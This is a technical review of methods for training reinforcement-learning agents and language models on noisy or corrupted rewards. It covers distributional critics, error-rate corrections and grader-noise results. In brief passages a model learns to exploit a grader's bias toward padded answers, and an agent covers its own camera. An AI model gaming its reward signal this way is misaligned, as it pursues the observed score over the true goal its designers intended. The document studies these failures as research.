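In each training cycle, the program compares the critics in order of increasing bin count and records how much the loss rises at each step. It votes for the last number of bins before the rise becomes larger again. Older votes gradually lose weight, and the critic with the most votes corrects the rewards. This rule can choose too few bins. If the three observed values in the example had probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the loss would rise by 0.33 from one bin to two and by 0.57 from two to three, so the program would vote for two bins.

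In a simulation with five true bins, the lowest loss rose until the critic had five bins and then levelled off. In training runs on Hopper where the errors used ten bins, the loss similarly levelled off at around ten. In another Hopper test, with nine true bins, the agent's return peaked whenever the critic's number of bins was a multiple of nine. The additional critics add little training time. A run with the general version took 34 minutes, compared with 26 for plain PPO.

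The range of the bins also has to come from the data. The program uses the 1st and 99th percentiles of the rewards observed in the latest 20 epochs of 4,000 steps each. This excludes the lowest 800 and highest 800 of the 80,000 rewards, so a few extreme rewards cannot stretch the bins.

On HalfCheetah with clean rewards, this sliding window gave an average return of 2,698.0 over 50 seeds, compared with 1,667.9 when the program calculated the range from all past rewards. The full history includes the low rewards from early training, which keep the 99th percentile low long after the agent has improved.

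In a task where fewer than one reward in a hundred differs from zero, both percentiles would be zero and the bins would have no width. The experiments did not reveal this problem because their robot tasks give informative rewards at almost every step.

### Results when rewards move between bins

For the main tests, Chen and colleagues divided the reward range into 6, 10 or 16 bins and introduced errors by moving 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of the rewards from their true bin into another one at random. Each moved reward kept its position within the bin. With four MuJoCo tasks, this gave 48 settings, and each score is an average over 50 seeds.

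The table shows the returns when half of the rewards are moved, averaged over the three numbers of bins. The averaging estimator is Romoff and colleagues' method, which replaces every reward with a prediction trained on squared error. The informed critic is the basic version, which is given the correct range and number of bins, while the general critic infers both.

| Task | Plain PPO | Averaging estimator | General critic | Informed critic |
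|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,015 | 1,968 | 2,713 | 2,739 |
| HalfCheetah | 868 | 1,204 | 2,383 | 2,259 |
| Walker2d | 1,402 | 1,535 | 2,124 | 2,159 |
| Reacher | −47.7 | −76.8 | −18.2 | −5.8 |

Chen and colleagues count a method as best or tied if its return is within 5 percent of the highest. By this rule, the general critic was best or tied in 44 of the 48 settings against plain PPO and the averaging estimator. The detailed results confirm this count, with the general critic scoring highest outright in 40 settings and tying in 4. The averaging estimator was best or tied in 12. It was the best method in all four settings that the general critic lost, three of which had only 10 percent of rewards moved.

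The gains were small at 10 percent because there were few errors to correct. Averaged over the three numbers of bins, the HalfCheetah returns were 2,483 for plain PPO, 2,630 for the averaging estimator and 2,536 for the general critic. The large gains came at 30 percent and above.

The general critic also did poorly when the error rate was high and there were few bins. With 70 percent of the rewards moved, its HalfCheetah return was 2,054 with 16 bins, 1,618 with 10 and 540 with 6. Chen and colleagues note that the moved rewards are spread less evenly when there are few bins. An even spread over five wrong bins would put 14 percent of the rewards in each, well below the 30 percent that stay in the true bin. If the spread is uneven enough for a wrong bin to receive more than 30 percent, that bin becomes the most probable, and the program then moves even the correct rewards into it. This cannot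 happen when half or fewer of the rewards are moved, which fits the much better results at 50 percent.

The method suits these errors unusually well because they shift rewards by whole bins, which the correction reverses, and in most settings they leave the true bin as the most probable one. Chen and colleagues prove that such shifts can imitate any error that stays within the reward range, to within one bin's width. The model can therefore describe a wide variety of errors, but the proof does not establish that the critic can correct them. For example, if a grader accepts a certain kind of wrong answer 60 percent of the time, the most probable observed reward is 1, so the critic would change the correct zeros to 1 as well.

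The choice of loss affected results on every task. Besides the gains on HalfCheetah and Hopper, replacing ordinary cross-entropy with ordinal cross-entropy raised the informed critic's average return from 1,748 to 2,059 on Walker2d and from −12.2 to −7.8 on Reacher. In the HalfCheetah run with six bins, the critic trained with ordinary cross-entropy predicted the dominant bin well but classified almost everything else badly. With the ordinal loss, the critic soon learned to recognise the two rarer bins on either side.

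The method also worked on two simpler tasks from Wang and colleagues' experiments, again with 50 seeds. One was Pendulum, in which the agent swings a pendulum up and balances it, with 17 bins. With 70 percent of the rewards moved, the informed critic scored −149, the general critic −178, the ordinary algorithm −323 and the averaging estimator −444. At 90 percent, even the informed critic fell to −438.

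In Cart Pole, 10 to 40 percent of the rewards changed from 1 to −1. The informed critic scored between 332 and 455, compared with 252 to 394 for the ordinary algorithm. This is an easy case for a method that estimates the most common value, because every true reward is 1 and an estimator could succeed without distinguishing one situation from another.

Chen and colleagues also compared their critics with Wang and colleagues' correction, which is based on known error probabilities. Even with the true probabilities, that method did worse on average than plain PPO on HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

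### Results with other noise and with clean rewards

Chen and colleagues also tested two kinds of error that do not move rewards by whole bins. The first added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 1.5 or 2. The second replaced 10 to 40 percent of rewards with a uniform draw between −1 and 1 or, in a harsher version, from the whole range of rewards in the task. Each score is an average over 20 seeds.

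Averaging over the noise levels leaves 12 comparisons, with three types of noise on each of four tasks. The general critic was best or tied for best in 10, and the averaging estimator and plain PPO in 7 each, so most of this noise did little harm even to plain PPO. The clearest exception was Reacher with noise drawn from the whole reward range, where the general critic scored −8.4, plain PPO −31.4 and the averaging estimator −43.5.

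One of the published averages appears to be wrong. The summary lists a return of 2,332 for the general critic on HalfCheetah with draws between −1 and 1, but the four scores that Chen and colleagues list for that case average 2,784. With the higher figure, the critic would be best or tied in 11 comparisons instead of 10.

With clean rewards, the three methods performed about equally well on most tasks:

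| Task | Plain PPO | Averaging estimator | General critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,123 | 2,689 | 2,754 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,621 | 2,736 | 2,698 |
| Walker2d | 2,222 | 2,237 | 2,129 |
| Reacher | −4.9 | −5.5 | −4.9 |

Replacing correct rewards therefore did little harm. The low score for plain PPO on Hopper is odd, because the same algorithm scored about 2,700 there with Gaussian noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that a little noise helps the agent explore, an effect that Wang and colleagues also observed. So a better score on Hopper doesn't necessarily reflect more accurate rewards.

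### Why two papers disagree about replacement

The averaging method of Romoff and colleagues beat their baselines in every test with Gaussian noise or random replacement. When Chen and colleagues later tested it with the same kinds of error, it beat plain PPO in only 13 of 28 combinations of task and noise level and tied in one. When rewards moved between bins, it beat plain PPO in 24 of 48 settings.

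The results varied widely by task, which the overall average does not show. When rewards moved between bins, the averaging estimator beat plain PPO in all 12 settings on Walker2d and in 10 of 12 on HalfCheetah, but in only 2 of 12 on Hopper and in none on Reacher. Chen and colleagues suggest that the estimator has to learn the structure of the rewards, and that lower variance only sometimes outweighs this drawback. Reacher's rewards may be especially hard to learn because they include a penalty on the agent's exact torques.

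The size of the noise relative to the rewards probably explains much of the disagreement. In Romoff and colleagues' Hopper experiments, the strongest Gaussian noise was nearly three times as large as a typical reward after scaling. Chen and colleagues' Hopper agents earned around 2,700 in at most 1,000 steps, or at least 2.7 per step. If the program did not rescale these rewards, noise with a standard deviation of 2 was only about three quarters of a typical reward, and a random draw between −1 and 1 was also small.

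The baselines support this explanation. On HalfCheetah, the strongest Gaussian noise left Romoff and colleagues' better baseline with a negative return. In the later test, plain PPO's return fell only from 2,621 to 2,453, so reducing variance could recover little.

The training procedures also differed. In the later test, the agents trained for two million steps instead of one million, and the value network trained for 80 iterations on each batch of 4,000 steps. A value network trained this much averages out much of the reward noise by itself. Chen and colleagues took the estimator's network size and learning rate from Romoff and colleagues, but they do not mention the original method's gradual switch from observed to predicted rewards.

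Bias also helps explain the results in the tests with moved rewards, because averaging does not remove it. Wang and colleagues had already argued that the averaging method suits noise centred on zero but not more general errors. Bias cannot explain the results with Gaussian noise, where the average is correct.

The later test used 20 or 50 runs for each score instead of ten, so its results are less likely to be due to chance. It does not refute the earlier finding, because it used different conditions. Replacing rewards with an average seems to help when the noise is large compared with the rewards and the value network cannot remove it alone.

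### Rewards that depend on other agents

Rewards can also vary because several agents are learning at once. Suppose two robots have to push a heavy box, and each earns 10 if both push and 0 otherwise. A robot whose partner pushes half the time will sometimes get 10 and sometimes 0 for pushing, in situations that look the same to it. None of these rewards is corrupted. To judge the action, the robot needs the average, 5, whereas the most common value would be 0 or 10, depending on which happened slightly more often.

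*Distributional Reward Estimation for Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent its own reward estimator and treats the other agents as part of the environment. The estimator takes the agent's observation and predicts the mean and standard deviation of the reward for each action the agent can take. It trains on the Gaussian loss plus a penalty on large standard deviations and widely varying means.

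The program then combines the observed reward for the chosen action with the predicted means for the others, weighting each by the policy's probability of choosing that action. For example, an agent might choose among three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It takes the first and observes a reward of 4, while the estimator predicts means of 1 and 0 for the other two. The combined reward is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.3. If the observed reward is wrong by 2, the combined reward changes by only 1.

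In the version used for the main results, the critic learns from this combined reward but the actor's update uses the observed reward, so the method only partly replaces observed rewards. The predicted standard deviation affects how the estimator trains, but it does not reduce the weight of doubtful rewards in the agents' updates. The calculation also needs a list of possible actions, so it does not apply directly to robots with continuous controls.

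Hu and colleagues compared seven methods on three simulated games with between two and ten agents. They scaled the scores in each test so that the worst method received 0 and the best received 10. Their method averaged 9.80, compared with 9.10 for an estimator that predicts a single number and 9.08 for MADDPG, a standard multi-agent algorithm without a reward estimator. Their method beat the single-number estimator in 23 of 27 tests.

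Most of these gains were small when the rewards were exact or had slight random noise. With noisy rewards, for example, three agents in a navigation game scored −161 with the new method and −186 with the single-number estimator. The gains were much larger in a third condition, where ten agents in the same game scored 133 with the new method and −2,900 with the single-number estimator. But MADDPG did better than the new method under this condition in all three versions of a treasure-collecting game.

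In that third condition, Hu and colleagues added roughly the number of the chosen action to its reward, so action 3 earned about 2 more than action 1. This gives certain actions a nearly fixed bonus instead of adding noise around a correct average. Scores that were negative in the other conditions became positive in most of these tests, which suggests that the scores include the bonus. If so, the largest gains show that the agents became better at collecting the observed reward, but are little evidence of whether the estimator helped them pursue the true one.

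## Correcting biased rewards with estimated error rates

When reward errors are biased in one direction, an estimator that averages observed rewards learns the wrong average. If the designer knows how often each kind of error occurs, they can calculate the true reward from that average with simple arithmetic. The training program replaces each observed reward with a corrected number from a fixed table, which depends only on the possible reward values and the error rates.

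### The correction for two reward values

Suppose a grader should give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but it accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 30 percent of right ones. Its false-positive rate ρ₀ is then 0.1 and its false-negative rate ρ₁ is 0.3. Wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.1, and right answers receive 0.7.

Subtracting 0.1 from every reward moves the averages to 0 and 0.6. Dividing by 0.6 then moves them to 0 and 1, the true rewards. In general:

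r̂ = (r̃ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

Wang and colleagues, who adapted the idea from research on mislabelled training data, call r̂ the surrogate reward. In this example, an observed 1 becomes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and an observed 0 becomes −0.1/0.6, or about −0.17. The table applies this to 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers:

| | Observed 1s (now 1.5 each) | Observed 0s (now −0.17 each) | Average corrected reward |
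|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 300 | (1,050 − 50) / 1,000 = 1 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 900 | (150 − 150) / 1,000 = 0 |

The correction does not identify which rewards are wrong, so a filter cannot use it to decide which ones to discard. The 100 wrong answers that the grader accepted now receive 1.5 each, more than before, and the 300 right answers that it rejected receive −0.17 each. The errors cancel only over many answers.

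Removing the constant matters in the earlier maze, where both error rates were 0.1 and wandering forever looked better than exiting. After correction, each step of wandering averages 0 and exiting averages 1. But the estimate of ρ₀ must be accurate. If the program uses 5 percent instead of 10, each step of wandering still averages 0.06, and those steps add up to 5.9. The agent prefers to exit only if the estimate is above about 9.2 percent.

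### More than two reward values

With more reward values, the correction uses the whole confusion matrix C, which has one row for each true reward. The corrected rewards must average out to the true reward in every row, which gives one equation per row. Solving them together amounts to inverting the matrix:

R̂ = C⁻¹R

R is the list of possible rewards and R̂ the list of numbers that replace them. For example, suppose a task has rewards of 0, 1 and 5, with these error rates:

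| True reward | Observed as 0 | Observed as 1 | Observed as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The first row requires an observed 0 to stay at 0. In the second row, 0.8 times the new value of an observed 1 must equal 1, so that value is 1.25. In the third row, an observed 1 contributes 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5 to the average, and an observed 5 must contribute the other 4.5. An observed 5 occurs half the time, so its new value is 9.

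The equations have no unique solution if one row is a mixture of the others, for instance if two true rewards produce the same pattern of observations. Continuous rewards must first be grouped into bins. Wang and colleagues used 17 bins for Pendulum, which already requires a matrix of 289 entries.

The method also assumes that the same matrix applies in every state. Wang and colleagues show that it extends to a separate matrix for each state, which would suit the shower robot. The program would then have to estimate each matrix from its own state's data alone.

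### What the correction costs

The correction restores the reward's scale and zero point but adds no information. In the binary example, dividing rewards by 0.6 multiplies their variance by 1/0.6², or about 2.8, so the variance for right answers rises from 0.21 to 0.58. The gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers also grows, from 0.6 to 1, so telling them apart takes as many samples as before.

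Wang and colleagues prove that if the error rates are known, Q-learning with corrected rewards converges to the optimal values with probability 1, under standard conditions on its step sizes. For a simplified form of Q-learning, their upper bound on the number of samples needed is 1/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)² times the bound for learning from true rewards. This factor is 2.8 in the example and 100 when both rates are 45 percent.

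When the two rates sum to 1, the formula divides by zero. For instance, with ρ₀ at 0.4 and ρ₁ at 0.6, the grader accepts 40 percent of both wrong and right answers, so its verdict carries no information. When the sum is close to 1, small errors in the estimated rates cause large errors in the corrected rewards. When the sum exceeds 1, the formula works again if the rates are known. If both are 0.7, an observed 1 becomes −0.75 and an observed 0 becomes 1.75, which reverses the verdicts of a grader that is usually wrong.

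A program can reduce the variance by mixing the corrected reward with the observed one, though this leaves some of the bias. It can also average the corrected rewards.

### Estimating the rates by majority vote

The rates are rarely known in advance. Wang and colleagues estimate them from repeated observations of the same state and action:

1. The program stores every observed reward for each pair of state and action.
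2. It takes the most common value for each pair as the true reward.
3. It counts how often the stored rewards differ from that value, over all pairs, and fills in the confusion matrix.
4. It inverts the matrix, corrects the rewards and repeats the estimate as more data arrive.

If one pair has seven 1s and three 0s, the vote gives 1 and the three 0s count as false negatives. If another has one 1 and nine 0s, the vote gives 0 and the single 1 counts as a false positive. These two pairs give an estimated false negative rate of 30 percent and an estimated false positive rate of 10 percent.

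With few readings per pair, the majority vote is often wrong. If the true reward is 1 and 30 percent of readings are 0, the vote is wrong 22 percent of the time with three readings and 5 percent of the time with fifteen. Having few readings also makes the estimated error rates too low, because the readings counted as errors are always the minority. With three readings per pair, an average of only 21 percent of readings disagree with the vote, although 30 percent are wrong.

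The true reward for an action must also be the same every time. If an action's true reward is 1 in 70 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, the majority vote is 1. The program then counts the accurate 0s as false negatives, and the correction raises the average reward from 0.7 to 1, so the agent overvalues the action.

Few tasks repeat a state exactly, so Wang and colleagues grouped similar states. They used 80 groups for Cart Pole and 16,000 for Pendulum. For Atari, they treated a batch of 32 adjacent frames as one state and kept rewards for only the latest 1,000 states. Limiting the stored rewards also lets the estimates follow changing error rates. In a small test problem, the error rates began at 10 and 30 percent, as in the example above, and changed three times over 70,000 steps, and the estimated matrix adjusted each time.

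### Results on control tasks and Atari

When 70 percent of the rewards in Cart Pole flip from 1 to −1, the correction leaves an observed −1 unchanged and turns an observed 1 into 5.67, which brings the average back to 1. These are the scores for Q-learning, out of a maximum of 200:

| Rewards flipped | Observed rewards | Averaging only | Correction, known rates | Correction, estimated rates | Estimated rates plus averaging |
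|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 170.0 | 173.5 | 165.8 | 181.9 | 184.5 |
| 30% | 134.9 | 140.4 | 149.3 | 161.1 | 161.6 |
| 70% | 56.6 | 71.1 | 177.6 | 172.1 | 182.3 |

The correction makes little difference when the error rate is 10 percent but a very large difference when it is 70 percent. At 70 percent, four other algorithms scored between 12 and 19 using the observed rewards and between 83 and 191 using rewards corrected with estimated error rates. Each score comes from about three runs, so the small differences between scores with known and estimated error rates may be due to chance.

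Majority voting as published cannot explain the success at a 70 percent flip rate. When a true reward of 1 flips that often, most readings are −1, so the vote takes −1 as the true reward, and a correction based on it would make the average reward −1. A true reward of −1 that flips 30 percent of the time produces the same mix of readings, so the observed rewards alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The program presumably had other information about the errors.

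Wang and colleagues trained agents with PPO on five Atari games and compared the total scores. The published gains from correcting rewards with estimated error rates, relative to uncorrected rewards, were 84.6 percent at a noise level of 10 percent (the listed scores give 82), 80.8 percent at 30 and 648.9 percent at 70. The gain at 70 percent noise is so high partly because the uncorrected agents had learned almost nothing. The correction also failed in some games, which the totals don't show. At 30 percent noise, it raised the score in Carnival from 920 to 4,094, but made no difference in Phoenix and lowered the score in Seaquest from 409 to 262. The correction also did less well in the robot tests of Chen and colleagues.

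### Estimating the errors of automatic graders

A language model rarely writes the same answer twice, so voting over repeated answers is impractical. Recent studies measure the grader's errors directly instead.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, set aside 20 percent of the training problems, for which they had correct answers. They spoiled half of the answers by changing numbers or adding bugs to code, then counted the grader's mistakes on both halves. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this gave about 747 right and 747 wrong answers. Their graders were reward models that score answers:

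| Reward model | Task | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Code | 53% | 23.3% |

Spoiled answers may be easier to reject than the language model's own mistakes, in which case the estimated false-positive rates are too low.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training. Their main grader is a program that compares final answers. They send a random tenth of the answers it rejects to a small language model for a second opinion, which they call an appeal. Suppose the program accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. If the language model overturns 14 of the 60 rejections it checks, about 140 of the 600 rejected answers were probably right, and the estimated false-negative rate is 140/(140 + 400), or 26 percent. They average this estimate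 over recent training steps.

The estimate assumes that the first grader accepts no wrong answers and that the second is reliable. The first assumption looks reasonable, since the rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none in a check of 500. The assumption about the second grader looks weaker, because a language-model grader wrongly accepted 168 answers in the same check. If the second grader was wrong to overturn half of the 14 rejections, the estimated rate would fall from 26 percent to 15 percent.

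### When group scoring cancels the correction

Both studies trained with variants of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

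Subtracting the average reward of a group of answers and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction. Suppose a grader gives three of eight answers a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so accepted answers have an advantage of 1.29 and rejected ones −0.77. If the grader accepts 10 percent of incorrect answers and rejects 30 percent of correct ones, the corrected rewards are 1.5 and −0.17, with an average of 0.458 and a standard deviation of 0.807. The advantages are still 1.29 and −0.77.

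To avoid this, El Mansouri and colleagues mainly use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation. The subtraction still removes the constant, so the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁), which is 1.67 in the example. For ordinary GRPO, they divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. If half the answers are right, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.67, of which 0.42 comes from grading errors and 0.25 from the true rewards.

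Cai and colleagues test two methods. Their backward correction uses the formula for r̂, subtracts the average of the other answers in the group and divides by a scale that does not depend on the current group. This also amounts to multiplying the usual differences by a constant. Their forward correction gives each accepted answer a weight of ρ₁ and each rejected one a weight of ρ₁ − 1, so it needs only the false-negative rate. In the example, the weights are 0.3 and −0.7:

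- Right answers average 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0.
- Wrong answers average 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.7) = −0.6.

Training therefore discourages wrong answers on average, which makes right ones more likely because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1. Unlike ordinary GRPO, the forward method does not subtract the group's average reward. It therefore discourages all eight answers to a problem if the grader rejects them all, whereas ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from that problem.

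### Gains for language models

Cai and colleagues trained four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the average percentage of answers that were right:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
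| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points, and the published error margins on each average were 0.4 to 1.2 points. Appeals without the correction did worse than the checker alone for three of the four models. The correction added little overhead, since one full training run needed about 8,000 second opinions.

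Correction helps less consistently when each model gets eight attempts at a problem and needs only one success. On that measure, two models scored slightly higher with the uncorrected checker, at 42.6 versus 42.4 percent and 27.7 versus 26.8 percent.

El Mansouri and colleagues first added artificial errors to accurate grades. These are the accuracies with 30 percent false positives and 40 percent false negatives under Dr. GRPO, where MATH is a set of harder problems than GSM8K:

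| Model and test | Accurate grades | Noisy grades | Noisy grades, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

With real reward models and estimated error rates, the correction raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.3 points for Qwen3-0.6B with either reward model, and by 4.5 or 6.7 points for Llama-3.2-1B, depending on the reward model. On programming problems, accuracy rose from 9.0 to 10.5 percent for the Qwen model and from 8.6 to 8.7 percent for the Llama model.

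The cause of these gains is uncertain. Under Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, 3.3 at the error rates in the table. Giving the reward more weight in training would have the same effect, but the main comparisons do not include an uncorrected run with that change. One result suggests that the size of the updates matters by itself. Llama-3.2-1B reached 65.7 percent with accurate grades, but 71.0 percent with the correction at 10 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives, even though an unbiased correction should at best match accurate grades. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation, which helps the model generalise.

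The results for ordinary GRPO also indicate how much scores vary for reasons other than the correction. Group scoring cancels the simple correction, so training with it should perform like uncorrected training, but with one reward model the two reached 72.8 and 76.5 percent. This 3.7-point gap is larger than the gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points from the full GRPO correction with the two reward models.

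### Gains for computer-use agents

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* applies the binary formula to agents that operate a desktop by clicking and typing. The model that judges success sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. The error rates come from a separate set of 840 tasks with known outcomes for each of three operating systems. The study used PPO to train either one agent for all three systems or a separate agent for each. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed:

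| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| One agent, observed rewards | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| One agent, corrected rewards | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| Separate agents, observed rewards | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Separate agents, corrected rewards | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

The correction helped in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.1 points with separate agents and 1.6 with a single agent. The results have no error margins, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. In the table, most of the improvement on OSWorld came from training on the uncorrected rewards, but the written conclusion describes them as slightly harmful there.

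Each separate agent had a single pair of error rates, so the correction again shifted and scaled all its rewards equally. The rates may also change as an agent improves and reaches screens unlike those in the calibration tasks.

### Whether grader noise does lasting harm

These studies disagree about what uncorrected errors do. Cai and colleagues call the uncorrected update biased, while El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, for each problem, constant error rates shrink the average update without changing its direction. Under Dr. GRPO, the average update is multiplied by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, or 0.6 in the example. The mathematics in the two papers is compatible, because Cai and colleagues also note that adding a constant to every reward leaves the average update unchanged. Under their model, then, the uncorrected update has the right direction on average but the wrong size.

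Under ordinary GRPO, the shrinkage depends on the problem's difficulty. With error rates of 10 and 30 percent, the factor is 0.61 for a problem the model solves half the time and 0.39 for one it solves 5 percent of the time. Noise therefore shifts weight away from the hardest problems in training, but it does not reverse the direction of the average update on any of them.

Smaller updates can still lead to a worse final model. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, and grading errors weaken the reward but not the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO then settles at a lower success rate. For Dr. GRPO, the same kind of calculation gives:

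final odds of success = original odds × exp((1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)/β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty. If the model starts at 20 percent and β is 0.5, it ends at 65 percent with accurate grades and 45 percent with the example's error rates. But Cai and colleagues set β to 0.001, and the formula then gives practically 100 percent in both cases. With such a weak penalty, noise should mainly slow learning, and a long enough run should reach nearly the same level as one with accurate grades.

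Some results fit this view. Uncorrected training was good enough for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, where the model lost only 0.2 points at error rates of 30 and 40 percent. On GSM8K with 5 percent false positives and 15 percent false negatives, Qwen3-0.6B scored 71.1 percent without correction and 71.8 percent with it.

Slower learning cannot explain some other results. When Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on noisy grades, its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 percent. With either correction, it stayed at about 74 percent. A model that only learned more slowly would not have lost knowledge it already had. The proofs describe the average update, but actual training uses a limited number of answers at each step, which introduces random errors. Those errors may have caused the drop, and the corrections may have prevented it partly by scaling the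 updates differently.

### Errors that depend on the answer

The proof about direction also requires the grader to make errors at the same rate for every answer to a given problem. In the earlier example of plain and padded answers, the grader's only error was to accept half of the wrong padded ones. If the model uses both styles equally, the overall false-positive rate is 30 percent and the false-negative rate is zero. Correcting with these rates gives:

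- Plain answers average (0.6 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.43.
- Padded answers average (0.7 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.57.

Training still favours padding, and the false-positive rate rises as the model learns to exploit the error.

Cai and colleagues tested a related case in which the false-negative rate was 5 percent for answers in some formats and 45 percent in others. The false-positive rate was 20 percent for all formats. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3 percent before training and 17.6 percent after training on the uncorrected grades. It reached 31.2 percent with the backward correction and 31.9 percent with the forward correction. A correction that uses constant error rates cannot remove the difference between formats, so much of this gain probably came from the change in how the program scaled its updates.

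Using a separate error rate for each style would correct the bias in the padding example. With a false-positive rate of 50 percent for padded answers and zero for plain ones, the corrected averages are 0.4 for padded answers and 0.6 for plain ones, which are the true success rates. But the designer must first discover that the grader treats padded answers differently.

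## When the true reward can be recovered and when it cannot

A designer can't detect a grader's bias towards padded answers from the rewards alone, because an unbiased grader would give the same 1s and 0s in a task where padding deserved higher marks. Everitt and colleagues proved that this difficulty applies to every agent, with or without a reward estimator.

### Two worlds with the same observations

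Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and any true reward function and any pattern of errors are possible. Then for every world there is another in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r, and the errors differ so that the agent observes the same rewards.

For example, the house robot might observe a reward of 1 for standing in the shower and 0.8 for baking cakes:

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward, first world | True reward, mirror world |
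|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the first world, the sensor fails in the shower. In the mirror world, it works there but exaggerates the reward for baking. If the robot spends a share p of its time in the shower, its average true reward is 0.8(1 − p) in the first world and 0.2 + 0.8p in the mirror world. These averages always add up to 1, so changing p raises one by as much as it lowers the other.

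Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in. The robot's regret per step is 0.8p in the first world and 0.8(1 − p) in the mirror world. Its worst-case regret is the larger of the two, which can be as high as 0.8 and is lowest, at 0.4, when the robot divides its time equally. The theorem generalises this result by showing that no agent can reduce its worst-case regret below half of the highest possible regret.

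A reward estimator does not change this, because it trains on the same observations in both worlds and so makes the same predictions. Wang and colleagues point out that the theorem does not contradict their correction, which assumes random errors with fixed probabilities and so excludes most of the worlds the theorem allows.

Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough by itself. Everitt and colleagues also study an agent that treats observed rewards as evidence about the true ones, much as an estimator does. Suppose there are ten states, the agent can go to any of them and stay there, and it knows that at most two are corrupt. After exploring, it stays in the state it expects to be best. But its observations also fit a world where that state earns 0.1, the lowest possible reward, and a state with a low observed reward actually earns 1. The agent can't rule out that world because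 only two of its states are corrupt, and in it the agent earns 0.9 less per step than it would in the best state.

### Six assumptions

Methods that work do so by ruling out most of the possible worlds. These are the main assumptions they use:

| Assumption | A case that breaks it | Methods that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs determine the true reward | A delivery earns more if it is on time, but the inputs do not include a clock | Residual filters, majority voting, the distributional reward critic |
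| Similar situations have similar true rewards | A cup is safe 1 cm inside the table's edge and breaks 1 cm outside it | All neural-network estimators |
| Errors average out or are a minority in each situation | A sensor fails on 60 percent of visits to one corridor | Averaging needs the errors to cancel; medians and most filters need them to be a minority |
| Errors do not depend on the policy | An agent learns to cover its own camera | Corrections that use error rates measured in advance |
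| The agent has visited the situation often enough | A robot has used an emergency exit once | Majority voting, medians, trimmed means |
| The true reward does not change over time | A warehouse starts paying for careful handling instead of speed | All methods that learn from stored rewards |

An estimator that doesn't take elapsed time as input makes correct delivery rewards look wrong, just as the state-only estimator did with the rewards for gentle and violent movements. Replacing the rewards with their average is harmless if traffic causes the delays, because the agent only needs the average. If the robot causes the delays by moving too slowly, replacing the rewards removes its incentive to move faster. Majority voting can fail in both cases because it assumes that the true reward is fixed.

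A network that gives similar predictions for similar situations will blur a sharp change in reward. If a safe cup earns 1 and a broken one −20, a network that cannot separate the two positions predicts −9.5 for both. Each correct reward then differs from its prediction by 10.5, so a threshold of 5 flags them all. A table with a separate entry for each situation avoids this problem.

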